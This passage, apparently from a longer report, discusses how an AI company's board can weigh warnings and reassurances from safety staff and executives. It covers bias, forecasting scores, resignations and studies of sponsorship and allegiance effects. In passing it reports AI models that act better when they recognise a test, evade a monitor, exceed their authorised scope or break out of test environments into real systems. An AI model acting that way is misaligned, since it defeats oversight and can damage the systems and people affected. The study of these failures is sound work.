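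Now suppose the monitor missed only 8 of the 200, or 4%. The model passes, but the team says the margin is too thin. Anyone can check part of this judgement with arithmetic. A monitor with a true miss rate of 5% would miss 8 or fewer out of 200 about a third of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the true rate is below the limit. A larger test would help settle that.

The rest of the team's case is harder to check. The researchers suspect the model behaves better when it recognises a test, and from experience they think the monitor will do worse in real use. They have no file that would let an outsider confirm this, so the directors have to decide how far to trust them. In Young and de‐Wit's model, a warning loses more than half its effect when the probability that the staff are biased rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The same rise would have made almost no difference to the claims the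 laboratory could check by rerunning the logs.

Executives should get the same treatment. If they say that a 4% miss rate leaves plenty of room, they are also making a judgement, and their interest in the launch becomes relevant.

### Deciding what to check and what is missing

Even a director who fully accepts the objection can use incentives to decide where to check. Outside tests take time and money, so a board can't order one for every claim. It should start with claims that would change its decision if they were false, especially those whose speakers would gain from an error. Krabbe and Walton similarly treat a charge of bias as shifting a burden that the accused can still meet. Wilma could admit that people expect a coal director to play down acid rain, then point to an independent investigation that reached the same conclusion she did.

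A mistake about motive does less harm when it affects only how closely directors check a claim. If they wrongly suspect an honest researcher, they pay for a test that confirms her report, whereas discounting the report could lead them to release a dangerous model. They need to check both sides, because a board that audits only the safety team will find only that team's errors and may come to think that executives don't make any.

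A board can also use incentives to guess what a true report leaves out. Ballantyne notes in passing that a wise juror expects a lawyer to find experts who favour her side, and may discount their testimony without thinking any of them biased. Selection can mislead a board in the same way. Suppose the safety team's tests produced 2,000 forbidden actions, of which the monitor missed the same 70, and the team reported only the 200 from the tasks where the monitor did worst. The logs would be accurate, but the overall miss rate would be 3.5%, which is within the limit.

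Rerunning the logs would not necessarily reveal whether the team had chosen its tests selectively. A rerun would show a lower miss rate if the team had picked 200 actions on which the monitor did badly by chance, but it would confirm the 35% if the team had picked a kind of task that the monitor handles badly. The directors therefore need a list of every test the team ran, and the laboratory should also choose some tasks itself.

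The full list might not reassure directors. Safety staff are supposed to look for weak points, and a model that can evade the monitor on one kind of task might do most of its damage there. The board needs both figures, 35% on those tasks and 3.5% overall. Executives have a reason to select favorable results, so directors should ask them how many versions of a test the company ran before the model passed one.

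### Scoring past predictions

Directors could also stop guessing at motives and keep score. Before each release, both sides would state the probability of some event that people can later verify, for instance that outsiders will get the model to give forbidden instructions within a month. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average of

(probability stated − outcome)²,

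where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe.

Suppose the event follows 4 of 10 releases. The safety staff said 70% every time, and the executives said 10% every time. Both sides scored 0.33. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so both sides did worse than a person who knew nothing. The directors can now correct both forecasts towards 40% without asking whether money, fear or ignorance caused the errors.

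An average score can hide how well a forecaster tells bad releases from good ones. Suppose one researcher said 90% before each of the 4 bad releases and 60% before each of the 6 good ones. She was too gloomy overall, and her score is a modest 0.22, but she separated the bad releases from the good ones perfectly. A board that discounted her as an alarmist would lose its best source. The staff who said 70% every time gave the board no help in telling the releases apart.

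Scores are much less useful for judging forecasts of catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a catastrophe at 4% a year, the figure that Paul Christiano gave for the next year, and another puts it at 0.1%. After ten years without one, the record would favour the optimist by only about 1.5 to 1. Directors who began by thinking the two equally credible would still give the pessimist a 40% chance of being right. A single catastrophe would favour the pessimist by 40 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use to the board.

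Warnings also prevent the events they predict when the board acts on them. Suppose the staff give 20 warnings, of which 10 are correct. A board with good judgement acts on 8 of the correct ones and 2 of the false ones. It ignores the other 10, and 2 of those come true. Judged on those 10, the staff were right 20% of the time, although half of all their warnings were correct. The safety staff will look less accurate as the board gets better at recognising correct warnings.

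A board can avoid part of this problem by scoring predictions that its own decisions do not affect. It could ask each side to predict what an outside laboratory will find before the release, or what will go wrong with a rival's model already on sale. Someone neutral should choose the questions, or each side will pick easy ones. Even then, a researcher who thinks an exaggerated number will save lives may accept a bad score, and so may an executive who wants to launch. A team that predicts ordinary failures well has earned trust about those, but that trust may not extend to an accident that has never happened.

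## The case for giving extra weight to statements against interest

Forecasting records take years to build, and a board may have only weeks to decide about a claim it cannot check. Directors can still ask whether the speaker would be worse off if others believed the claim. If so, it is a statement against interest, such as a warning from an executive whose shares would fall, or a reassurance from a researcher whose budget depends on concern about AI risk. On this view, directors should give such statements extra weight and discount claims that suit the speaker, whichever side they come from.

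### Experiments on unexpected speakers

In *Fact or Fiction*, a dissertation on why people believe the news, Blom (2013) traces the reasoning to the psychologist Harold Kelley. Listeners try to explain why a speaker said something, and both self-interest and the facts are possible explanations. A lawyer's praise for her own client could come from either, but self-interest cannot explain her criticism of him, so listeners tend to conclude that she is being candid.

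In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how persuasive people are when they argue against their own interest. They gave junior high school pupils an argument about how much power the courts should have and attributed it to either a criminal or a prosecutor. When the argument was for more powerful courts, the criminal was more persuasive. In a second experiment, according to Blom, the two were almost equally persuasive when each argued against his own interest.

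Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published a more detailed test in 1978. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the design. Students read about a small western town whose main employer was polluting a river. A fast clean-up might ruin the company, but a slow one might leave the river permanently damaged. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the fast clean-up. The researchers varied whether students were told he had worked with industry or with environmentalists, and whether his audience was company workers or a mixture of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. The speech was more persuasive when the lawyer's past or his audience had led students to expect the opposite position.

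The students doubted the speeches they expected for two reasons. They thought the lawyer with an environmental past was sincere but that his past had distorted his view of the facts. They thought he was insincere when he was telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear. The first suspicion is of something like motivated reasoning and the second is of strategic misreporting, so ordinary listeners seem to recognise both.

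These experiments measured what people believed, and nobody could say whether the students were right about the river. The effect is also uneven. In a 1975 study that Blom describes, listeners thought a hippie who opposed marijuana and a trainee priest who favoured it were more honest than speakers with the expected views, but only the hippie changed attitudes more. Wood's follow-up with 288 students does not resolve this, because its results section and discussion report opposite effects on opinion.

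Blom argues that surprise makes a statement more believable only when the listener distrusts the speaker. Blom showed 1,329 American adults the same headline about a growing number of polar bears, attributed to CNN, Fox News or no source. The results broadly supported the prediction that people believe a distrusted network more when its report is unexpected, and a trusted network more when its report is expected. A director who trusts the chief executive may therefore find the executive's usual reassurance easier to believe than a rare warning, although the warning is probably better evidence.

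### The arithmetic of a surprising report

The figures for statements against interest come from the earlier invented example. In it, executives reassure the board about 70% of dangerous systems and 95% of safe ones, so they warn about the other 30% and 5%. Safety staff warn about 90% of dangerous systems and 30% of safe ones, so they reassure the board about the other 10% and 70%. The table shows how each report changes the estimate of directors who start out believing there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous.

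| Report | If dangerous | If safe | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives reassure | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| Executives warn | 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% |
| Safety staff warn | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| Safety staff reassure | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The rule gives more weight to warnings when they come from executives and to reassurances when they come from researchers, so it is not designed to favour either side. If the board heard an executive's warning and a researcher's independent reassurance about the same system, the two would almost cancel out and leave the chance of danger at 8.7%.

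The rule works only if directors correctly judge which statements go against the speaker's interest. Suppose executives start to benefit from warnings because investors take danger as a sign of a powerful product, and they now warn about 40% of dangerous systems and 25% of safe ones. The ratio of these rates falls from 6 to 1.6, and a warning raises the chance of danger only to about 15%. The executives flag more of the dangerous systems than before, but each warning is weaker evidence because they also flag many more safe ones.

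Even partial doubt about whether warnings hurt the executives removes much of the extra weight. If directors think warnings are equally likely to hurt or help the executives, they should expect the executives to warn about 35% of dangerous systems and 15% of safe ones. The ratio of those rates is 2.3, so the chance of danger after a warning is about 21%. That is much closer to the 15% for warnings known to help the executives than to the 40% for warnings known to hurt them.

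### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there and two months before his first shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. Mint reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. His work would suffer in a slowdown, and because he was not on the safety staff, the complaint that people take safety jobs because they already expect disaster applies less to him.

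Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving, so he had none that could lose value if he then criticised the company. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had presumably vested their stock. They gave up less by leaving, but a public warning could still cost them money if they kept the stock. That risk can matter a great deal to a former employee. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company and was "stressing" about locked-up OpenAI equity that made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth.

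Coxon also still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and suggested that a temporary pause on improving models might be necessary, which would probably reduce the value of that equity. But a scandal confined to Anthropic could help OpenAI, so his remaining stake is a better reason to believe him when he criticises the whole industry than when he criticises Anthropic alone.

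Coxon also gained an audience. Mint reported that his post had more than 125 million views, and fame can lead to jobs, donations and speaking fees. But this counts against his sincerity only if he expected it when he posted, and few people expect to reach 125 million views. The next researcher to resign will have seen what happened to Coxon, so directors would have more reason to wonder whether that researcher wants publicity.

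Coxon's most informative statement may be that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He told Mills this and said he was worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. He had just resigned in protest, and a specific accusation against the company would have strengthened his case, so the statement went against his new interest. It covers only what one researcher saw in four months, but it deserves extra weight for the same reason his resignation does.

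It also narrows his warning, which was mainly a forecast about an industry under pressure. That forecast does little to help a board decide whether to release a particular model. His claim that models "know when they're being tested" could be more useful to directors, because they can ask an outside laboratory to check it.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, he risked losing his vested equity by refusing to sign an exit agreement that banned him from ever criticizing the company. In a report on these agreements, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Kelsey Piper described such equity as "likely worth millions of dollars". Kokotajlo estimated that his equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

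After Piper's report, Altman said he had been unaware of the clause, as Getahun reported for Business Insider. OpenAI withdrew the threat, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

This outcome does not weaken the evidence that Kokotajlo was sincere, because he could not have known about it when he refused. Even if he thought there was only a one in five chance of losing the equity, he was accepting an expected loss of about 17% of his family's wealth. An employee who refused similar terms today, knowing that OpenAI had backed down, would be taking a smaller risk, so the refusal would be weaker evidence of sincerity.

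Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI and did not yet know what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. His refusal was good evidence that he really had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership, the reason he gave for leaving, but it gave no information about any particular model.

His sacrifice in 2024 doesn't lend support to everything he has said since. He now leads an organisation known for forecasting AI disasters, so another warning fits his reputation and probably helps his fundraising. Announcing that he had been far too gloomy would now be the statement against interest.

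### GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies also sometimes act against their apparent interest. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, OpenAI in September 2026 shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Executives who give up a launch seem to take at least some dangers seriously.

But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and withholding a bad product costs little. Suppose a launch would bring in $500 million, while refunds, lost customers and lawsuits would cost $450 million. Shelving the model would cost the company $50 million, a tenth of the lost revenue. If those costs were $600 million instead, shelving the model would save $100 million, so even a company that cared only about money would shelve it.

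Directors can ask the finance department for both figures. They would learn more about their executives from a decision about whether to release a model that worked perfectly for paying customers but also gave criminals useful help. Withholding that model would be expensive, and most of the benefit would go to people outside the company.

Admissions of failure raise a similar problem, because they are less against a company's interest when the failure is likely to come out anyway. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in the summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Both paused some evaluations. The announcements were embarrassing for companies preparing to sell shares. But Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was the victim in OpenAI's case, had disclosed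 the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

A small admission can also help the person who makes it. Blom describes research suggesting that customers may find a salesperson more sincere for mentioning a product's drawbacks. An executive could likewise admit a minor flaw to make the reassurance that follows more believable to the board. Directors should ask whether the admission, if true, would change their decision. If it would not, the executive gave up very little by making it.

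### Sincerity and accuracy

A large sacrifice is good evidence against strategic misreporting, since few people will give up a fortune for a claim they think is false. It is much weaker evidence against motivated reasoning or a selection effect, because a researcher can honestly hold a belief she picked up from her friends and give up a great deal for it.

Blom describes a 1967 experiment by the psychologist Daryl Bem in which people watched someone tell another person that a dull task was enjoyable. Observers who believed he was paid $1 to say so thought he enjoyed the task more than those who believed he was paid $20. The smaller payment made him seem more sincere, but the task was equally dull in both cases.

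In Young and de‐Wit's model, a sincere speaker's warning carries little weight if she is unlikely to be an expert. Suppose a speaker's sacrifice convinced the directors that she was impartial, but they thought the probability that she was an expert was only 0.2. Her warning would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raise their estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to about 14%. The directors suspect the ordinary safety staff in the table of some bias, but a warning from them raises the estimate to 25% because they are more likely to be experts.

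Listeners may also check a speaker less carefully once they believe she is impartial. Wood and Eagly found in 1981 that students paid less attention to the details of a message when it contradicted what they expected from the speaker. In a 1995 study, Joseph Priester and Richard Petty found that people who dislike effortful thinking could accept weak arguments from a speaker they considered honest. Other experiments have found that surprise makes people pay closer attention, so directors may not all react the same way. A board can guard against this by asking for the same logs and outside tests whether or not the speaker has given anything up.

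### People who disagree and stay

Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon while still working for the company, according to Fortune. They risked their managers' displeasure but did not give up their shares. A board that judged statements only by what the speaker had sacrificed would give theirs less weight than Coxon's, even though, as current employees, they might know more about the next model.

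Staying at a company is almost no evidence that an employee is unworried about AI risk. Suppose 5% of seriously worried employees resign in public, and 1% of the others do so for different reasons. A worried employee is then five times as likely as an unworried one to resign in public, but almost as likely (0.96 times) to stay. Worried people may stay because they have families to support, need the job for their visas, or think they can do more good inside the company.

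A single resignation may also be weak evidence of danger at a large company. Suppose each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees has a 1 in 5,000 chance of resigning in public alarm in a given year if its systems are safe, and a 1 in 500 chance if they are dangerous. If employees decide independently, at least one would resign this way in about 65% of safe years and in almost every dangerous one. Learning only that someone had resigned should raise a 10% estimate of the chance of danger to about 14.5%. Directors would learn much more from the number of resignations, because these figures imply about one in a safe year and eleven in a dangerous one.

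If directors listen mainly to people who resign, they give worried employees a reason to leave and may lose those best able to test the next model. One alternative is to let a researcher stake part of her bonus on what an outside laboratory will find, so that she would lose money for being wrong instead of for speaking up. The bet would discourage bluffing, but debating experiments by Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that it might not correct an honest mistake.

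## Does money distort judgement more than mission or career does?

Critics of AI executives tend to assume that money distorts judgement more than a cause or a career does. Critics of safety researchers suspect conviction more, because a person can remove a financial interest by selling shares but has no similar way to remove a belief. If either group is right, directors have a reason to discount one side more heavily before hearing from anyone. A direct test would give similar people the same facts to judge, with money at stake for some and a cause or a career at stake for others. Nobody seems to have published such a test on people who judge AI systems, so most of the evidence comes from studies of bankers, drug researchers, forensic psychologists and psychotherapists.

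### Bankers who believed in the housing boom

After the American housing market crashed in 2007 to 2009, many people assumed that Wall Street had seen the danger and kept selling bad mortgages anyway. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by using public records to see which homes bankers had bought and sold for themselves. It compared 400 mid-level managers from the registration list of a 2006 conference on securitisation (bundling loans and selling claims on the repayments) with 400 share analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law.

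A manager's job might have rewarded her for optimism about mortgages, but it didn't pay her to buy a second house. If she had expected a crash, she would have sold property in 2004 to 2006, or at least not bought more. In 2005 the managers bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones about 12 times per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. They also sold homes at a slightly lower rate than the analysts in each year from 2004 to 2006. The gap in buying between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California than in New York, where prices rose and fell less sharply.

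The managers' optimism cost them money. All three groups would have done better from 2000 to 2010 by keeping the homes they started with, but trading reduced the managers' returns by about 2.7 percentage points more than it reduced the analysts'. Managers who sold mortgage securities did about 6 points worse than those who bought them, although the public most suspected the sellers of knowing the truth.

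So most of these managers seem to have been sincerely wrong. The study is much weaker evidence that money made them wrong, because Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot distinguish between reasons why the managers were unaware of the bubble. People who were already optimistic about housing may have chosen to work in it. Prices had also risen for years, and even someone who reasoned well from the available information might have missed the bubble.

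The managers' rising incomes may explain some of their purchases, though they were no more cautious relative to income than the other groups. The researchers also could not see whether anyone had bet against housing in other ways, such as selling homebuilders' shares short.

According to an earlier version of the study (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2013), if Wall Street helped to relax lending standards for risky borrowers, it apparently did so without expecting a wider crash. An AI executive could likewise know that her company had skipped a safeguard and sincerely believe that no disaster would follow. If directors asked her only whether she thought the model was safe, she could answer honestly without telling them about the skipped safeguard.

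### What a drug company's money changes

Medicine has far more data on money. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

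Sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely as other studies to reach favourable overall conclusions, though the reviewers rated that evidence as low quality. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. A director with a company's test report should therefore read the results before the summary.

The usual checks on a trial's quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were similar to the others on most of these checks, and they more often reported adequate blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. A board could miss a similar bias if it checked only whether its company had run each safety test properly.

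One innocent explanation for better results in company-funded trials is that companies fund trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. To address this, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only 1 of the 3 with other funding. Across all the drugs in the study, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations.

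Most of this gap came from which trials companies published. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, the gap shrank, and Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had chosen more favourable doses, patients or trial lengths. Suppose a company runs ten trials of two equally good drugs, and five favour its own. If it publishes those five and only two of the others, 71% of the published trials will favour its drug, even though no researcher's judgement has changed.

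The best evidence that money biases medical research mainly concerns which results reach readers. A manager who leaves a trial with unfavourable results unpublished may be hiding them, or may honestly think the trial was flawed. Either way, asking the researchers whether they were objective would not reveal the problem. The sponsorship effect was smaller after leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, though other practices changed in the same period. An AI company could similarly register each safety test with its board before running it, so that the board could see if a result was missing.

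The effect of money also seems to grow with the amount at stake. Oostrom found a larger sponsorship effect for drugs with bigger markets. That gives directors some reason to worry more about the results a company selects for a flagship model than about those for a minor update.

### Experts who were told whose side they were on

Experts in court often agree with the side that hired them, but this may be because lawyers look for experts who already agree. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that studies of real cases cannot settle whether it is. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey by Chevalier and colleagues of 109 experts who assess sex offenders. The survey found that those who usually worked for the defence preferred ways of reporting a score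 that made the risk look as low as possible. They may have learned this preference from defence work, or defence lawyers may have hired them because they already had it.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested experts whom lawyers had not chosen. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and deceived some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, confirm that the assignment was random, so any consistent difference between the two groups' scores had to come from what happened after the experts learned their side. Such a difference is called an allegiance effect, the tendency of experts to find in favour of the side or theory they are attached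 to.

Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes an experiment in which experts had little contact with the side they supposedly worked for. Each spent 15 minutes with a lawyer, who gave a pep talk suited to that side, and then scored three or four files for $100 each. On a checklist for psychopathy, the prosecution's experts still gave scores about three points higher on average than the defence's. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary disagreement should produce a gap that large, in that direction, less than 3% of the time.

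The difference between the two groups reached 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. Palo Alto University points out that it was smaller on a second instrument, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement. An expert's experience, specialty and attitude towards sex offenders did not predict the difference.

Experts on both sides received the same fee whatever score they gave, so direct payment for a particular answer cannot explain the result. But an expert might have hoped that a satisfied client would hire her again, which is a career motive, or she might have wanted to help her team. The experiment cannot separate these motives. It shows only that taking a side can shift trained people's judgement within an afternoon, even without a large sum of money or a long-held belief to influence them.

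Other experiments support this. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file about a road accident and had them bargain as plaintiff and defendant. Each also predicted what a judge would award. Predictions were further apart, and more negotiations failed, when people learned their role before reading the file rather than after. Both groups bargained over money, so the difference came from reading the evidence as a partisan. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele found that debaters came to believe the side they had been randomly assigned, though they had no financial stake in which side was true.

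In *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations Is Not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions*, students played expert witnesses in a child abuse case. Across three experiments with 143, 139 and 123 students, they leaned towards the side that had appointed them, and telling them to consider arguments for and against did not eliminate the bias. However, each side's appointment letter emphasised different parts of the file, so some of the bias may have come from that difference in emphasis.

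In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, which side hired the mock experts had no statistically significant effect on how credible they rated a statement. All the groups concentrated on evidence against the statement, though those working for the defence did so more. German rules require experts to rule out every alternative explanation before they call a statement credible. A firm burden of proof like this may leave less room for loyalty to the hiring side, but one ambiguous result can't establish that.

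These experiments suggest that the name and instructions of an AI company's safety team could bias its members even if they had no prior fear of AI. Someone whose job is to find danger has a side to argue for, as does someone whose job is to get a model ready for launch. An easy precaution is to have a few reviewers read the test results and write down their estimates before anyone tells them which team they will advise.

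### Commitment to a theory

Psychotherapy research offers the closest parallel to a mission. Researchers who compare two treatments have often invented one of them, trained in it or spent years promoting it. In 2013, Thomas Munder and colleagues combined the existing meta-analyses (studies that pool many trials) and found a moderate association between the treatment researchers favoured and the treatment that did better in their trials.

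A therapy researcher's allegiance to her own method may distort research in the same ways as a sponsor's money. She might train the therapists better in that method, compare it with a weak version of the rival, or report only the outcomes that suit her. But her allegiance could also partly reflect earlier evidence, because good researchers should come to prefer treatments that work.

An executive's optimism is hard to interpret because someone with good evidence that a company's products were safe would be more willing to hold its shares, and safety researchers' worry is just as hard to interpret.

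Money and theory can also push in the same direction. *Sponsorship bias in the comparative efficacy of psychotherapy and pharmacotherapy* (2017), a meta-analysis of treatments for adult depression, found that industry-funded trials seemed to "subtly" favour drugs over psychotherapy. A drug company would want to fund a psychiatrist who already believes in drugs. If her results favour the drug, an outsider cannot tell whether to blame the grant or her belief.

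### Whether a belief can be a conflict of interest

Medical researchers disagree about whether to treat beliefs and careers as conflicts of interest. In 2016 Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued in PLOS Biology that having an interest is different from having a conflict of interest. Everyone who studies a subject has beliefs, experiences and ambitions, and nobody can remove them. They thought listing these alongside industry payments confused policy and drew attention away from the financial ties that had been shown to bias research.

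Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth argued in the Journal of Medical Ethics in 2018 that there is no meaningful conceptual distinction between financial and non-financial conflicts of interest, and that there are few practical differences. They also argued that the two are often entangled, so policymakers who consider only financial conflicts will misunderstand those too.

Bero and Grundy are right that there is more research on financial bias, but that is partly because it is easier to study. Most trial reports declare who paid, and very few declare what the investigators hoped to find. The smaller amount of evidence about non-financial bias doesn't show that the bias is small. Bero also co-wrote the Cochrane review with four others, so she has a professional stake in the importance of financial bias. Her own account would class this as an ordinary interest, while Wiersma and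 her colleagues would have grounds to call it a conflict.

For a board, the two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because one concerns which interests a rule can remove and the other concerns which distort judgement most. A company can bar members of its safety committee from owning shares, but if it tried to bar them from having views about AI, it would end up with people who had never thought about the subject. A ban on shares can therefore make sense even if shares distort judgement less than convictions do. To offset members' convictions, the company can choose people who disagree with each other.

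The argument about entanglement applies strongly to Anthropic employees who have pledged shares to charity. If the company made one of them sell her shares, she would lose her stake in the share price but still believe in the cause.

### How far the sizes can be compared

The studies measure different things, so nobody can put them in a single ranking. Even the same data can suggest a large or small effect depending on the measure. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (about 92%) favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding (about 80%). The trials funded only by industry were therefore about 1.15 times as likely to favour the sponsor. The study reports the ratio of the odds, which is 2.9, and a director who heard that figure might imagine a far bigger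 gap.

| Source | What differed between the groups | Size of the difference | What the comparison leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Working in securitisation or as a share analyst | About 12 against 7 home purchases per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Whether pay, selection or past prices caused the optimism |
| Cochrane | Industry or other sponsorship | Favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as common | Whether companies test better drugs |
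| Oostrom | Sponsorship by the drug's maker, with the same drugs compared | 0.17 standard deviations | Whether sponsors changed the trials in ways the data do not show |
| Murrie and colleagues | Belief about which side had hired the expert | Up to 0.85 standard deviations | Whether loyalty or hope of more work caused it |

The last two rows both use standard deviations, but they aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that taking a side is five times as powerful as money. The 0.85 is the largest gap that Murrie and colleagues found, and it separates two groups biased in opposite directions, whereas most of Oostrom's comparisons set an interested party against someone with no stake in the drug. If the two groups were equally biased, each would account for about 0.43. The units also differ, because one study measured the spread of experts' opinions and the other the spread of drugs'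 results. And a drug trial records patients' symptoms under blinding, which gives loyalty much less room to affect the result than scoring a stranger's personality from a file does.

A pep talk and a small fee produced a large difference among trained professionals, which undermines the assumption that non-financial pressure must be weak. But none of these studies measured the effect of a stake worth billions, so they don't show that it is small.

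How much room a task leaves for judgement may matter more than whether a person's stake is money, mission or career. Experts' loyalty made less difference on the more structured instrument, and sponsorship made less difference once researchers had to register their trials. This is encouraging for directors, who can change how the company runs and reports its tests much more easily than what its staff want.

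An invented example shows what a bias of this size would do to a report. Suppose safety staff score each system for danger and warn the board about any system that scores above a fixed limit. Without bias, dangerous systems score on average one standard deviation above the limit and safe ones one below it, where a standard deviation is the usual spread of scores for a single system. The staff would then warn about 84% of dangerous systems and 16% of safe ones. A warning would be 5.3 times as likely for a dangerous system as for a safe one, so it would raise the chance of danger from 10% to about 37%.

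If loyalty to the cause added 0.43 standard deviations to every score, the staff would warn about 92% of dangerous systems and 28% of safe ones. The ratio of these rates would fall to 3.3, and a warning would raise the chance of danger from 10% to about 27%. With the same bias in the other direction, executives' reassurances would lower the chance of danger from 10% to about 3.3% instead of 2.1%. Directors should discount both kinds of report in this example, but ignoring either one would be a bigger mistake than taking it at face value.

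### Several stakes in one person

The medical and legal studies mostly examine one pressure at a time, while a person at an AI company may be under several. If a safety researcher's mission and her shares push in opposite directions, she could end up closer to a neutral judgement than someone with only one strong bias. Directors therefore learn little from the number of interests on a disclosure form until they know which way each one pushes on the question at hand.

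The housing study's test of sincerity partly works for AI. Cheng and colleagues used managers' home purchases as evidence of their beliefs, rather than trades in their own company's shares, because loyalty can affect what employees do with those shares. For the same reason, an AI founder who keeps his stock gives only weak evidence that he believes his products are safe, and he may sell some for unrelated reasons, such as buying a house. A better clue would be whether he lets the company's newest model manage his own email and bank account without supervision.

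That clue would reveal what he thinks about ordinary failures, but almost nothing about his view of catastrophes. A person who expected a housing crash could protect himself by renting, but someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't protect himself by selling something or moving. His private choices may look the same whether he thinks the chance is 0.1% or 10%.

### A study that could settle it at AI companies

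An experiment could directly compare how money, mission and career affect judgement if the researchers knew the right answers. They could train some models with hidden faults and others without, then give AI company staff the same test logs and ask for the probability that each model is faulty. One group would receive a flat fee. A second would earn a bonus if the company's review panel approved the model. For a third, the same sum would go to a cause they had chosen if the panel approved it. A fourth would learn that a manager who wanted approval would write their next performance review.

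Because the pressures from money, mission and career would all favour approval, the researchers could compare them on one scale. They would then repeat the experiment with the pressures favouring rejection. Directors could also use the results to calculate a likelihood ratio for each group.

The researchers would need about 100 people in each of four groups, or 400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.4 standard deviations between two of the groups. They would need nearly 1,600 to detect a shift of 0.2. The smaller experiment is feasible at a company the size of Anthropic, but the larger would probably need several companies to take part.

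Experimenters cannot give people $20 billion or a belief they have held for ten years, and a donation to a favourite charity is only a rough stand-in for a mission. The researchers could study these motives more directly by asking real employees for written risk estimates every month. At Anthropic, people who joined at different times begin vesting in different months. If employees' estimates of danger fell when they began vesting, while those of colleagues hired a little later stayed the same, money would be the likely cause, because the start of vesting gives people no reason to change their convictions.

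The employees would have to trust that their managers could not see their answers, or the study would mostly measure fear of the managers. An outside group should hold the data, register the design and commit in advance to publishing the result. An AI company that paid for a study of its own executives' bias would have the same reason to withhold an unwelcome finding as a drug company has to withhold a failed trial.

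## Do employer and profession predict who fears AI?

Until someone runs such an experiment, surveys of AI researchers offer a rougher test. If money shapes beliefs about AI risk, researchers at companies should fear AI less than researchers at universities. If mission and career shape those beliefs, people who work on AI safety should fear it most.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the October 2023 survey, which went to people who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but released the results only in September 2026, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania. *Why do Experts Disagree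 on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares safety researchers with academics and industry professionals. In June and July 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed people who had posted AI papers online, and they published the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026).

| Survey | Question | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
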